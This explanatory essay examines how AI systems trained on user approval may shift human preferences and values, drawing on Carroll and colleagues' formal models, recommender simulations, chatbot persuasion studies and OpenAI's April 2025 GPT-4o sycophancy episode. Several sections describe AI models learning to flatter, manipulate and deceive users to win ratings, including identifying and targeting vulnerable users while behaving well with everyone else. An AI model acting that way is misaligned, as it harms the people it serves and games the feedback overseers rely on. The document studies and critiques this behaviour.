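# Changes in human values under AI: whether an AI should manage them, and whose judgement counts

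## What it means for a person's values to change

What people want and care about changes over a lifetime. Upbringing, work, illness and reading all contribute, and so now do AI systems that recommend, advise and converse. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people want them to, has mostly treated those wants as fixed. If they can change, and AI can help change them, then there is no single set of wants for an AI system to follow.

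Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, illustrate the difficulty with a woman called Alice, who has health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to disregard all that and order her fast food. The assistant must go against either her earlier request or her later one.

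In a second version, developers have trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training it learned that soothing her worries about her health raises her satisfaction more than continually encouraging good habits, so it soothes her. She ends up eating badly without guilt, is truly satisfied, and even approves of the assistant's influence. At the start, Alice would have been horrified by this and called it manipulation. Carroll and colleagues ask whether such an assistant still counts as aligned, and which of her preferences should have authority.

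A preference is a ranking of options by how much a person wants them at a given time. On a tired evening, for example, Alice ranks a burger above a salad. A value is a lasting standard by which a person judges many different choices, as someone who values health may do with food, jobs and holidays. Psychologists use the word in much the same way. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) describes values as abstract ideals that serve as guiding principles in life and do not shift easily with circumstances. A higher-order preference is a preference about which preferences to have. Alice's first instruction suggests that she has one, since she expects to crave fast food and would rather not crave it. Reflective endorsement is the approval a person gives, or would give, after careful and informed thought. The contented Alice approves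 of her new habits, but her approval may not be informed, given where her calm came from.

Value drift is a gradual change in values that nobody chose or aimed at. The second Alice is a borderline case because, although neither she nor the developers intended her to stop caring about her health, training rewarded the assistant for causing this. Her earlier self and later self, meaning Alice before and after the change, disagree.

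In the first version, Alice's values may not have changed, since she could value health as much as before and still order the burger. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, distinguish four layers of preference: short-term wants, goals pursued as a means to an outcome, commitments tied to a person's identity, and abstract values. They cite research showing that people give extra weight to whatever is immediate, so someone who plans to wait while both options are distant often changes their mind as the moment approaches.

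### Three changes that look alike

When someone who used to choose one thing now chooses another, at least three different histories could explain the change. An observer who sees only the choices cannot easily tell them apart.

When a person's preference changes, they may have learned a better way to get something they already wanted. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, imagine a person who is offered a choice of two lottery tickets and is indifferent between them. The person then learns which ticket is the winner and wants that one, but what they care about has not changed. Strohmaier and Messerli call the new preference derived, because it rests on a belief and another preference (for winning over losing). They call a preference fundamental if none of the person's other preferences justifies or underlies it.

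The person may instead have discovered what they already valued. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of durian, a fruit that people report either loving or despising. Someone who has never eaten durian can't learn its taste from other people's descriptions, but after one mouthful they know what it tastes like and how much they like it. Plausibly, the mouthful gave them this knowledge without changing their palate.

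Coming to value something new is another kind of change. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, describes someone deciding whether to adopt a child. This person has a close group of friends, spends much of their free time helping to run an evening club for cognitively disabled adults, and prefers that life to being a parent. They also know that after adopting they would love the child and prefer being a parent. The switch is hard to describe as correcting a mistake, because the person foresees it and still, for now, prefers not to adopt.

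The arrival of new information does not settle which of the three has occurred. Strohmaier and Messerli imagine an outgoing person who receives a letter announcing the death of someone they loved, and who afterwards has no taste for company. The loss of interest does not follow from the news in the way that choosing the left-hand ticket follows from knowing it will win; instead, the news changed the person. Similarly, if the assistant had shown Alice good evidence that her diet was harmless, she would have learned something about means, whereas soothing her affects how much she minds. A conversation can easily do both at once, which is part of why influence of this kind is hard to classify even with a full transcript.

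### How changes differ in pace, duration and cause

Pettigrew uses "preference" and "value" interchangeably, so the cases he collects range from passing temptations to changes in a person's whole outlook. The cases differ in the speed, duration and cause of the change.

| Pace | Duration | Cause | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | Lasting | Nothing specific | A person moves from the political left to the right with age, or the other way |
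| Abrupt | Lasting | Something outside the person | A diagnosis of serious illness rearranges what a patient cares about |
| Abrupt | Lasting | A result of the person's own choice | Someone with little time for family has a child and comes to value family life more |
| Gradual | Lasting | A result of the person's own choice | A recruit who dislikes conformity joins the police and slowly becomes more conformist |
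| Abrupt | Brief | A result of the person's own choice | Someone logs on to social media for five minutes and then wants to stay for thirty |

In the social media case, the person at one o'clock ranks five minutes online first, staying off second and thirty minutes last. Five minutes after logging on, they rank thirty minutes first. Once they log off, their original ranking returns. Most people side with the one o'clock self, and Pettigrew suspects this is partly because the later preference is so short-lived and depends on being in a particular situation. When a change lasts, the old ranking doesn't return, so this reason for siding with the earlier self no longer applies.

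The first Alice looks like a case of temptation. The second Alice fits none of the five rows well. Her change is gradual and lasting, and it was caused by an outside system that gained from it. She chose to use the assistant, but nothing suggests that she knew what it does to people, whereas a police recruit knows roughly what the job does to people.

According to *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Bardi and colleagues measured the values of police trainees in England before training and again nine months later. Their results pointed towards self-selection, meaning that people who already hold certain values are more likely to develop them further than people who hold opposing ones. This suggests that an institution strengthens the values its recruits already hold more than it gives them new ones.

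Over longer periods, values change slowly, and mostly among the young. Leijen and colleagues followed 1,599 Dutch people, aged 16 to 84 at the start, through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. They compared how each person ranked nine values at the beginning and at the end, on a scale where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. The average was 0.61. Baby-boomers averaged 0.64 and Millennials 0.48, and the Millennials as a group came to care less about stimulation and power and more about security and self-direction. These figures probably overstate the change, because much of it is likely to be noise in the answers. When Leijen and colleagues looked at where people stood relative to one another on each value, the correlation was 0.44 over the full twelve years, but it was already only 0.53 between consecutive surveys, one to three years apart.

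### Becoming a parent

In 2014, the philosopher L. A. Paul named the most discussed kind of lasting change "transformative experience". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* sets out Paul's account. Through such an experience, a person learns what it is like, which they could not have known otherwise, and their core preferences and life goals change. Paul's main example is having a first child.

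The example is a problem for the ordinary theory of rational choice, under which people should take whichever option they most prefer. Pettigrew's chooser now prefers to stay childless but, after adopting, would prefer having adopted. Each decision would look right to the person who lived with its result, and the theory does not specify which set of preferences to use.

Several philosophers argue that people can learn something about what parenthood is like before becoming parents. Harman argues that looking after a much younger sibling, or watching a close friend become a parent, gives at least some evidence. Kind thinks someone with a good imagination can gradually work up to imagining it, starting from something like babysitting. Paul has replied to Harman that anyone who really learned what parenthood is like from earlier experience had already undergone the transformation then. That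 reply protects Paul's claim but makes it harder to test, since any successful foresight now counts as proof of an earlier transformation. Even if the objection succeeds, it applies only to the half of the account that concerns knowledge, because someone who could foresee parenthood in every detail would still have different preferences before and after it.

Studies of parenthood have found smaller changes in people's values than the philosophical accounts suggest. *Stability and change in major life goals during the transition to parenthood* compared 248 parents with 294 people in relationships without children, at two points in time, on six kinds of life goal, including achievement, variation, altruism and intimacy. The goals were highly stable, and their average levels hardly changed. Women without children put more weight on achievement and variation than mothers did, but *Mothers are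 less likely to endorse status-related life goals* (Ellwood, 2021) reported that mothers were already less drawn to status goals before their first birth. Some evidence does point to change. *Exploring the roles of human values and self-discrepancies in postnatal depression* (2023) cites a finding by Lönnqvist and colleagues that conservation values (security, tradition and conformity) became more important to mothers after a birth, but not to fathers.

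Questionnaires this broad could miss what Paul has in mind. A woman might rate intimacy as highly after her child's birth as she did before, even though she has rebuilt her life around the child. One could say that she has a new value, or that she has the old value directed at a new person.

### Whether anything stays fixed

That choice of description has long been disputed. In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that fundamental preferences never change and are the same for everyone. Strohmaier and Messerli discuss two of their examples. On this account, a heroin addict has not acquired a taste for heroin but wants euphoria, as other people do, and takes more heroin because past use has made euphoria harder to obtain. People who gave up jackets with shoulder pads had always wanted social distinction, and the jackets stopped providing it. Pettigrew illustrates the idea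 with someone who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a steam train at ninety, but at both ages wants whatever gives the most physical pleasure.

Some people in discussions of AI alignment defend a similar position. They separate terminal values, which a person holds for their own sake, from instrumental values, which serve the terminal ones, and hold that only the instrumental kind should change. Someone may want their political opinions to go on developing. On this view, those opinions were never terminal. The person's terminal value is a standard for how opinions ought to develop, which they would not want anyone to tamper with. The position is attractive for AI design because, if people have a fixed core of values, an AI needs to find and serve that core, and everything else can change as circumstances require.

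Strohmaier and Messerli reply that if preferences are brain states, and heroin disrupts how the brain works, it would be surprising if heroin left every fundamental preference unchanged. They expect the same of healthy events such as growing up and pregnancy. They add that the assumptions needed to keep tastes constant are often as ad hoc as the changes in taste they replace. Pettigrew argues that in the case of adoption, it is unclear what constant desire could play the role of physical pleasure, favouring childlessness before the child arrives and parenthood afterwards. One can always propose something abstract, such as fulfilment, but saying that a man who took up poetry was seeking fulfilment all along does not help us tell whether he might have taken up jazz instead.

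Another, more direct argument that values are malleable is that nobody starts life with a view on everything they will meet. New situations keep arising, some of them from technology (reliable contraception was one, artificial wombs may be another), and people have to form attitudes toward them. A defender of fixed values can answer that each attitude was already there in latent form, but that works only if it could not have developed differently. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or an adult who thinks a state with a firm monopoly on force is the best protection against violence. If experience decides between the two, the adult's value was not already present in the child.

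The fixed view, then, looks weak as a description of human psychology, and some who hold it concede that real people are too incoherent to have unchangeable terminal values and do drift. It is more plausible as an ideal, a claim about what people would want to protect if they had sorted out what they most care about. Its defenders still have to name the constant value before the change occurs, in enough detail to predict what the person will do. Those who think values are malleable must explain why most adults' values change so little in twelve years, and must avoid treating every puzzling choice as a change in values. They must also explain what is wrong with Alice's case, since if all her values can change, there may be nothing constant in her to measure the change against.

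A fixed core of values would not settle Alice's case either. She may have valued health for its own sake throughout, in which case the assistant taught her to neglect it. Or she may have valued it only as a way to peace of mind, and the assistant found a more direct way. Choosing between these readings requires a standard, which could be Alice's judgement when she gave the first instruction, her judgement later, when she was contented, some combination of the two, or a judgement about how the assistant brought the change about. It also requires a judge, who might be Alice, the assistant, the company that trained it or the public.

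## Why an AI rewarded for pleasing people may change what they want

Alice's assistant learned to soothe her because its developers had trained it to maximise her satisfaction. The argument that this sort of training tends to change people comes from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries actions, gets a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well.

A reward function is a rule that scores outcomes, and an AI is trained to pursue a high score, called the reward. A policy is a rule for how to act in every situation the system could meet. The planning horizon is the number of steps over which training adds up the reward, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected total over that horizon. A video recommender with a horizon of one step offers whatever the viewer is most likely to click on now. With a horizon of a thousand steps, it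 may offer something less tempting if that leads to more clicks later. If viewers' tastes shift along the way, that affects the total too.

### A model in which the person can change

Engineers usually describe such problems as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s, and a reward function R(s, a, s′). In this model, actions cannot alter the person whose wishes R represents.

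Carroll and colleagues change this in their dynamic-reward Markov decision process. They add a set of "cognitive states" the person could be in, each with its own reward function. R(s, a, s′; θ) is the score the person gives an event when in cognitive state θ. The transition function now covers the next state of the world and the next cognitive state together, so one action can change both the world and how the person scores later events. The same event can also get different scores in different cognitive states. For example, someone might rate a recommendation highly at midnight and poorly the next morning.

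A cognitive state includes preferences, values, beliefs, moods and anything else that affects how a person rates things. The definition is this broad because the techniques developers use to learn what people want cannot yet separate these influences. Someone who no longer wants breakfast because they have just eaten may therefore seem to have a new reward function, though Carroll and colleagues doubt that this should count as a real change. The model does not distinguish between learning a fact, discovering a taste and coming to value something new.

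Carroll and colleagues argue that the difficulty remains if one instead treats the person's mind as part of the world and keeps a single reward function. Someone must still decide whether an event should be scored by the person as they were before it or as they are after it. The most natural way of writing the single function assumes that the person at that moment should score it.

A problem is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal under every reward function that the person could come to have. Such a problem has no best policy until somebody decides which of those reward functions count.

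### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The main example is a man called Bob, who is either in his natural state or a conspiracy theorist. At each step, an AI system can show him conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist or keeps him one, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob scores being shown this material at −100 in his natural state and +100 as a conspiracy theorist. In his natural state, he wants the system never to show it to him, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but as a conspiracy theorist he always wants to see it, even if he were to stop being one. No policy is best by both sets of scores, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

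Suppose the system's developers decide that Bob should score each step as he is at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

total = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁; θₜ), summed over the steps t = 0 to H − 1

Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to this objective, since each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. If the system shows Bob conspiracy theories at every step, it loses 100 at the first step, while he is still his natural self, and gains 100 at each of the remaining H − 1 steps, for a total of 100(H − 2). If Bob scores each step of inaction at 0, showing him conspiracy theories scores the same as inaction over two steps and higher over three or more.

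Developers could instead use final reward, under which the person as they are at the end scores everything that happened. This has some appeal because people often judge things better in hindsight. The formula is the same except that θₜ becomes θ_H, the cognitive state after the last step. The initial loss also disappears, because the converted Bob scores his own conversion at +100.

| Number of steps (H) | Do nothing | Always influence, real-time reward | Always influence, final reward |
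|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −100 | 100 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| 3 | 0 | 100 | 300 |
| 10 | 0 | 800 | 1,000 |

The result does not depend on scoring inaction at exactly 0. In a mathematically identical example in the paper's appendix, inaction scores 10 per step, and influence still first outscores inaction at three steps, by 100 to 30. Elsewhere the appendix lists Bob's conversion as optimal at every horizon, which is true for final reward but is inconsistent with the real-time scores.

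This result depends on the scores chosen for the example. If Bob truly hated the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could score his conversion so low that no later gain would make up for it. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two could go on adjusting their scores forever. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points from one Bob are worth as much as 100 points from the other, which philosophers and economists dispute. A defender of real-time reward has to accept that assumption and the conclusion that follows from it, that Bob should become a conspiracy theorist.

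Influence is harder to defend in another of their examples, where the only thing in its favour is that it makes the person give higher scores. In a natural state, the person scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. In an influenced state, the same person scores inaction at 25 and influence at 20, so in both states they would rather the AI did nothing. Yet an AI maximising real-time reward would choose influence at every step but the last, because it keeps the person in the state where all the scores are higher. Over ten steps that policy earns 185, while constant inaction earns 50.

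Some influence may be acceptable. In the appendix example where inaction scores 10, Diana is tired and scrolling, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She does not want nudges while she is tired, but she does once she is energised. Many readers who want the system to leave Bob alone will be less sure about Diana, although the two cases are mathematically the same. Carroll and colleagues conclude that a system may not be able to determine which influence is acceptable from the structure of the scores alone.

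### When influence pays

Saying that an AI changed someone requires a baseline for comparison. Carroll and colleagues use an inaction policy, in which the AI does nothing. A policy influences the person if it changes the probabilities of the paths their cognitive state could take, relative to that baseline. An AI's objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy for that objective influences the person. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so it also covers cases where the AI changes people only as a side effect of pursuing its objective.

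Bob's case could be a quirk of its numbers, so Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result, Theorem 1. It covers problems with finitely many states and actions, no randomness in what follows an action, and two cognitive states: the original θ₀ and a changed θ₁ from which the person cannot return. Let r̄ be the average real-time reward per step in the very long run. Let s₀ be the starting state and s₁ the state just after the AI has changed the person. The theorem requires some policy π and some positive number ε such that

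r̄(π, s₁, θ₁) − max r̄(π′, s₀, θ₀) > ε

where the maximum is over all policies π′ that never change the person. If this holds, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive at any sufficiently long horizon.

If the AI can get more reward per step from the changed person than it could ever get from the original one, then with enough time its best strategy is to change them. The proof relies on the fact that the AI loses reward only once, while bringing the change about, but gains extra reward at every later step. If the AI loses 1,000 points by changing someone and each later step is worth one point more, the total gain exceeds the loss after about 1,000 steps.

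The condition is weak, because it requires only that the changed person be slightly easier to please on average. It can hold even if the person isn't gullible and the change isn't harmful. But the theorem does not limit how long a "sufficiently long" horizon may be, and for a change that gives up a lot of reward at first, it could be longer than any horizon developers use. The theorem also does not strictly apply to Bob, who returns to his natural state whenever the system leaves him alone, so the conclusion about him rests on the arithmetic alone.

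### Why changing the horizon does not remove the problem

Several researchers have recommended a short horizon as a remedy. If a kind of influence takes fifty steps to work, a system trained over a ten-step horizon cannot learn it. A short horizon also leaves less time for the reward gained by changing someone to make up for the reward lost in the process, which is why a system that plans only one step ahead under real-time reward does not change the natural Bob.

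In Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, a misleading headline brings the system more reward at the moment of the click than an honest news story would. But it also leaves the user disillusioned with the recommendations, which reduces the reward from everything the system shows afterwards. A system with a horizon of one counts only the immediate reward, so it shows clickbait every time. With a longer horizon, the later loss counts too, and honest news becomes the better choice. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

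However, lengthening the horizon can create other incentives. A system with enough time to learn that clickbait drives users away may also have enough time to learn how to make them addicted. The incentive for a single kind of influence can also appear and then disappear as the horizon grows. In another of the paper's examples, inaction scores 1 per step, while influence scores −10 at each of the first two steps and then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time. In total, influence scores less than inaction at horizons of up to five steps, more from six to fifteen, and less again from sixteen onwards. A designer who tested the system only at five and twenty steps would find no incentive for influence.

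A system's horizon can also be hard to determine. In 2016 YouTube chose each video according to how long it predicted the whole viewing session would last. Engineers repeatedly retrain recommenders on data from the previous version. Carroll and colleagues show that, if the predictions are accurate enough, this retraining produces the same policy as training over the whole session would, even though such a system appears to plan only one step ahead.

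### From recommender systems to language models

Carroll and colleagues trace the idea to earlier work, including Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019), which raises the concern that a system built to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy. Recommender systems were the obvious place to look for this behaviour, because companies had begun training them with reinforcement learning to increase long-term engagement.

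In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) explained that some preferences are easier to satisfy than others, perhaps because there is more content for them or because people who feel strongly about a topic engage more than people who are neutral. Standard engagement measures don't account for changes in users' preferences. A recommender that completely overwrote a user's preferences would still count as a success by such a measure if the user kept clicking.

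They tested this on simulated users, whose preferences lay on a single scale and shifted according to a model from earlier economic research. A recommender trained with reinforcement learning over a long horizon drove the users' preferences towards one point on that scale. A myopic recommender, which maximised only immediate engagement, pushed them the same way, but less strongly. When the users saw random content, their preferences stayed more spread out and drifted in the opposite direction. The relative strength of these effects fits the theory, and the myopic result supports the warning about short horizons. But the size of the effect depends on the rule the simulation used to change preferences.

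The link between training and influence is less direct in language models. Developers have commonly trained chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which paid annotators compare complete answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The annotators judge an answer after reading it, when any effect on their beliefs and mood has already happened. Carroll and colleagues therefore liken this method to final reward, with each piece of text in the answer as a step. An answer that flatters the annotator, sounds authoritative or hides an awkward fact can win the comparison by changing the annotator's beliefs or mood. If the whole answer counts as a single step, the method looks myopic instead, and flattery resembles clickbait.

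Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are loose. The comparisons depend, for instance, on the system being able to tell the rater's cognitive state. The incentive is also to influence the annotator, who is usually not the person who later uses the chatbot. The rater and the user are the same person when developers train on users' own ratings, such as those from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath a chatbot's replies. Ratings after every reply would approximate real-time reward, and one rating at the end of a conversation would approximate final reward.

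### An experiment with thumbs-up ratings

Williams and Carroll (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* by training language models with reinforcement learning on feedback from simulated users, in settings that resembled ordinary chatbot use. They started with a model that had already been through safety training and rewarded it for getting a thumbs-up, according to a talk by Carroll (2024), *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*.

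The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users to get good ratings. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with everyone else. Carroll's talk illustrates the problem with a simulated user called Pedro, whose methamphetamine addiction was recorded in the assistant's memory. A model could use details like this to tell users apart.

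When only 2% of users are vulnerable, a tester looking for such behaviour in randomly sampled conversations would find about 49 harmless ones for every one with a vulnerable user, and average satisfaction would look good. Williams and Carroll consider two possible remedies: continuing safety training alongside the new training, and having another language model filter out problematic outputs. Both would depend on a person or model recognising manipulation in a conversation that pleased the user.

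The theory describes manipulative strategies as a feature of the best possible policy, and the experiment shows that training can find them in practice. It does not show that these strategies change what people want. The users were simulated, and the models learned to win approval from those who would give it. A chatbot could do that by telling people what they already hope to hear, without changing their values. The models are also from 2024, and newer ones with different safety training might respond differently to the same reward.

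### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About six months later, on 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-4o trained with a similar reward signal. GPT-4o was a model in the company's chatbot ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that its responses were too focused on pleasing users. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act impulsively and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, which took about a day.

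OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of the causes, though the company calls it an early assessment. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI considered useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the company believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the effect worse, though OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

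The checks before release did not stop it. OpenAI's automated behaviour tests generally looked good, but none of the tests used to decide on release specifically measured sycophancy. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. Part of the evidence from the trial was thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped to cause the problem. A trial that measures approval is a poor check on a model that has learned to win approval, because a model that flatters users can score as well as one that helps them.

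OpenAI's first explanation, reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. In other words, the horizon was too short, as with clickbait. Measuring satisfaction over months might well have penalised flattery that users tire of, but it could also have rewarded any influence that made users lastingly easier to satisfy. OpenAI later promised other changes, including tests for sycophancy and a rule that problems with a model's behaviour can block its release even when user trials look good.

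The episode confirms that rewarding a chatbot for users' approval can help make it sycophantic in ways its developer did not intend. It is weak evidence for the rest of the argument, because the update was live for only a few days and OpenAI did not report in either of its accounts whether anyone's values or lasting preferences changed.

### From the optimal policy to a real product

The formal argument is about what an optimal policy would do, and no deployed system follows one. Training improves a system by trial and error, and may never find a plan that takes weeks to change someone and months to produce a reward. Recommenders also depend on predictions of long-term behaviour that are hard to get right, and many filter or reorder their suggestions to add variety, which may weaken any influence. The inaction policy is easy to define for Bob, but much harder to define for a product that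 someone has used every day for years.

A system that falls short of the optimum may still be harmful, though. The myopic recommender in the 2022 simulation shifted people's preferences without planning to, and a chatbot with no incentive to change anyone could still do so as a side effect. Some products, such as tutors and therapy chatbots, are also meant to influence their users. So a product might change its users less than the theory implies, or in ways the theory does not predict, and we can't tell which from its reward function alone. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice, and in 2024 they still left open whether recommenders in use discover harmful long-term strategies.

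## What studies have measured when AI shifts values and wants

Researchers have begun to measure some of the ways AI may affect real people's values, wants and judgement. They have studied whether a chatbot can change someone's moral ratings, how a month with a friendly AI changes what people want from it, and how often ordinary conversations put a user's judgement at risk. The evidence for short-term effects is fairly good, but the evidence for lasting ones is weaker than some of the papers' titles suggest. There is very little evidence on whether the people who changed think it was for the better.

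### Moral ratings after five minutes with a chatbot

For *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each participant read eight short descriptions of bad behaviour, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly, or a teacher hitting a student's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. They rated how immoral each act was from 1 to 9 and how much punishment it deserved, talked to a chatbot for five minutes, and rated the same act again. Two weeks later, 47 of them rated all eight acts again.

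In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the participant's rating, following instructions that depended on their first answer. If the first rating was above 5, the chatbot brought up things that might excuse the act, such as pressure on the person or harm that was easy to reverse. If it was below 5, the chatbot brought up things that made the act worse, such as foreseeable harm or the duties of a job. If it was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. It was instructed not to reveal which way it was pushing. In the other four rounds, a chatbot running on the same language model chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

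| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argued for a stricter view | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Argued for a more lenient view | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Talked about something else | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The stricter row covers fewer people because the other 21 had rated every act they discussed 5 or higher. Ratings moved the way the chatbot pushed, by about 1.25 points towards strictness and half a point towards leniency. Teng and colleagues also report that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks. The averages moved a little further, but the difference between the second and third ratings was not statistically significant in either direction. The more modest claim that the effect lasted is therefore the one worth testing.

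### Whether the ratings would have moved anyway

A rating reflects both a person's settled view and whatever happens to sway them at that moment. Someone who rates an act 8 out of 9 is probably judging it a bit more severely than usual, so if they rate it again later, the number will tend to be lower. Unusually low ratings tend to rise for the same reason. Statisticians call this regression to the mean, and it happens without any persuasion. It is a serious rival explanation here because the chatbot always pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the directions in which they would tend to move anyway.

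The results reported for the rounds about cats and dogs do not rule this out. The average rating barely moved, but it combines high and low ratings, so rises and falls cancel out. The paper's summary measure, a "persuasion index", has a related flaw. For the acts discussed, the index counts any movement towards the chatbot's goal as positive and expresses it as a share of the first rating. For the other acts, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative.

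Suppose the chatbot had no effect, but over two weeks ratings of 8 drifted to 7 and ratings of 3 drifted to 4. The index would average 0.23 for the discussed acts and 0.10 for the others, which would look like persuasion. A full point of drift is probably too much, but a smaller drift would distort the comparison in the same direction. At follow-up, Teng and colleagues found values of 0.158 for the discussed acts and 0.030 for the others, a difference that was only just significant (p = 0.043, against the usual cut-off of 0.05).

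Their supplement addresses the problem more directly by splitting the undiscussed acts into those that started above 5 and those that started below, and comparing each set with the discussed acts that started on the same side. Immediately after the conversations, ratings had moved only for the discussed acts, in both directions, so the immediate effect looks real. People are also unlikely to forget their first ratings within five minutes, so little regression would be expected by then.

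It is less clear whether the persuasion lasted until the third rating, two weeks later. Between the second and third ratings, scores for the undiscussed acts that had started high fell significantly, which Teng and colleagues attribute to regression to the mean. Scores for the discussed acts that had started high stayed roughly the same, and in the supplement Teng and colleagues treat this as proof that the persuasion lasted. But by the third rating both sets had fallen from their starting levels, the discussed acts before the second rating and the undiscussed acts after it. To show that the chatbot still made a difference, the supplement would need to compare the total fall from first rating to last in the two sets, and it does not. The persuasion may have been wearing off, raising scores for the discussed acts, while regression to the mean lowered them, leaving the average flat.

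Among acts that started with low ratings, the undiscussed ones also rose slightly, and the difference between discussed and undiscussed acts over those two weeks was not significant, though the comparison included only about twenty people. But the discussed acts had risen by nearly a point and a half overall, and some of that may well be lasting persuasion. A larger study could settle this, but it would also need rounds in which a chatbot discussed the act without taking a side, since five minutes of thinking about the teacher and the ruler might soften an extreme rating whatever the chatbot argued.

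Even a lasting shift need not be a change in values, despite the paper's title. The researchers chose acts that an earlier group had found middling, with average confidence in their ratings between about 3.6 and 5.5 out of 9. A participant who hears that the manager may have been under pressure could judge the act differently by the same standard, because they have more information. Someone who had come to care more about fairness would presumably also think that the manager deserved more punishment. The overall punishment index fits the first explanation, since it shifted slightly after the conversations and was back in line with the control rounds two weeks later. At follow-up, however, participants wanted more punishment for acts on which the chatbot had argued for strictness. Teng and colleagues point out that they had told the chatbot to target immorality only, and that punishment is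 partly a separate judgement.

### How far moral answers move without persuasion

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, measured how much people's moral answers change when nobody is trying to change them. They asked participants which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, given eight facts about each, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 of these choices, and six came up twice, with the patients and facts reordered so that participants would not recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions, over a period of up to two weeks.

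On average, people changed their answer to a repeated case between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They did so least often when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and more often when the facts were more evenly split.

These are choices between two options, so one can't subtract them from the nine-point ratings in Hong Kong. But they show that a changed answer to a hard moral question two weeks later is, by itself, weak evidence that anything influenced the person. Answers probably change most on acts like the Hong Kong ones, which people rated near the middle and without much confidence.

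Some of this instability may be more than noise. Some participants relied on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have been tired, or they may have learned what mattered most to them by making the choices. Keswani and colleagues could not tell which from the choices. Other participants kept changing how much weight they gave to each fact. When the researchers trained models to predict each person's choices, one common type of model was wrong 16 percentage points more often for the least stable group than for the most stable. An AI that learns someone's morals from a single session may therefore be learning partly from their mood that day.

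### Writing assistants that lean one way

An AI can also shift opinions without arguing for anything. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Independent judges found that the assistant affected the opinions in the posts, and the writers' answers to a survey afterwards had shifted too.

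Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University led a follow-up, published in 2026, in which an assistant offered biased autocomplete suggestions to people writing about societal issues. According to PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, attitudes moved by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, with some movement even among people who accepted none of the suggestions and were apparently influenced just by reading them. In one experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers could compare each person's answer with one they had given weeks earlier. This is a better safeguard than the Hong Kong design had, because the direction of the bias did not depend on a person's starting opinion.

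Scientific American reported that participants tended not to notice that the suggestions were biased or that their own views had moved, and that warning them before or after made no difference. If that holds up, a label saying that an assistant may be biased would do little to protect users.

Teng and colleagues also believe that their participants were unaware of the influence. Their evidence is that participants rated the persuading chatbot and the cats-and-dogs chatbot as about equally likeable and convincing. This evidence is indirect, because a person can notice that a chatbot is steering them and still like it.

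### Wanting an AI more while liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closer to measuring what people want out of life than studies of opinions on single questions do. Their paper, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, reports randomised trials with 3,534 British adults. It uses a distinction from research on motivation between "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, and "wanting", the drive to seek it out again. The two usually go together, but in addiction they can separate, so that people pursue something they enjoy less and less.

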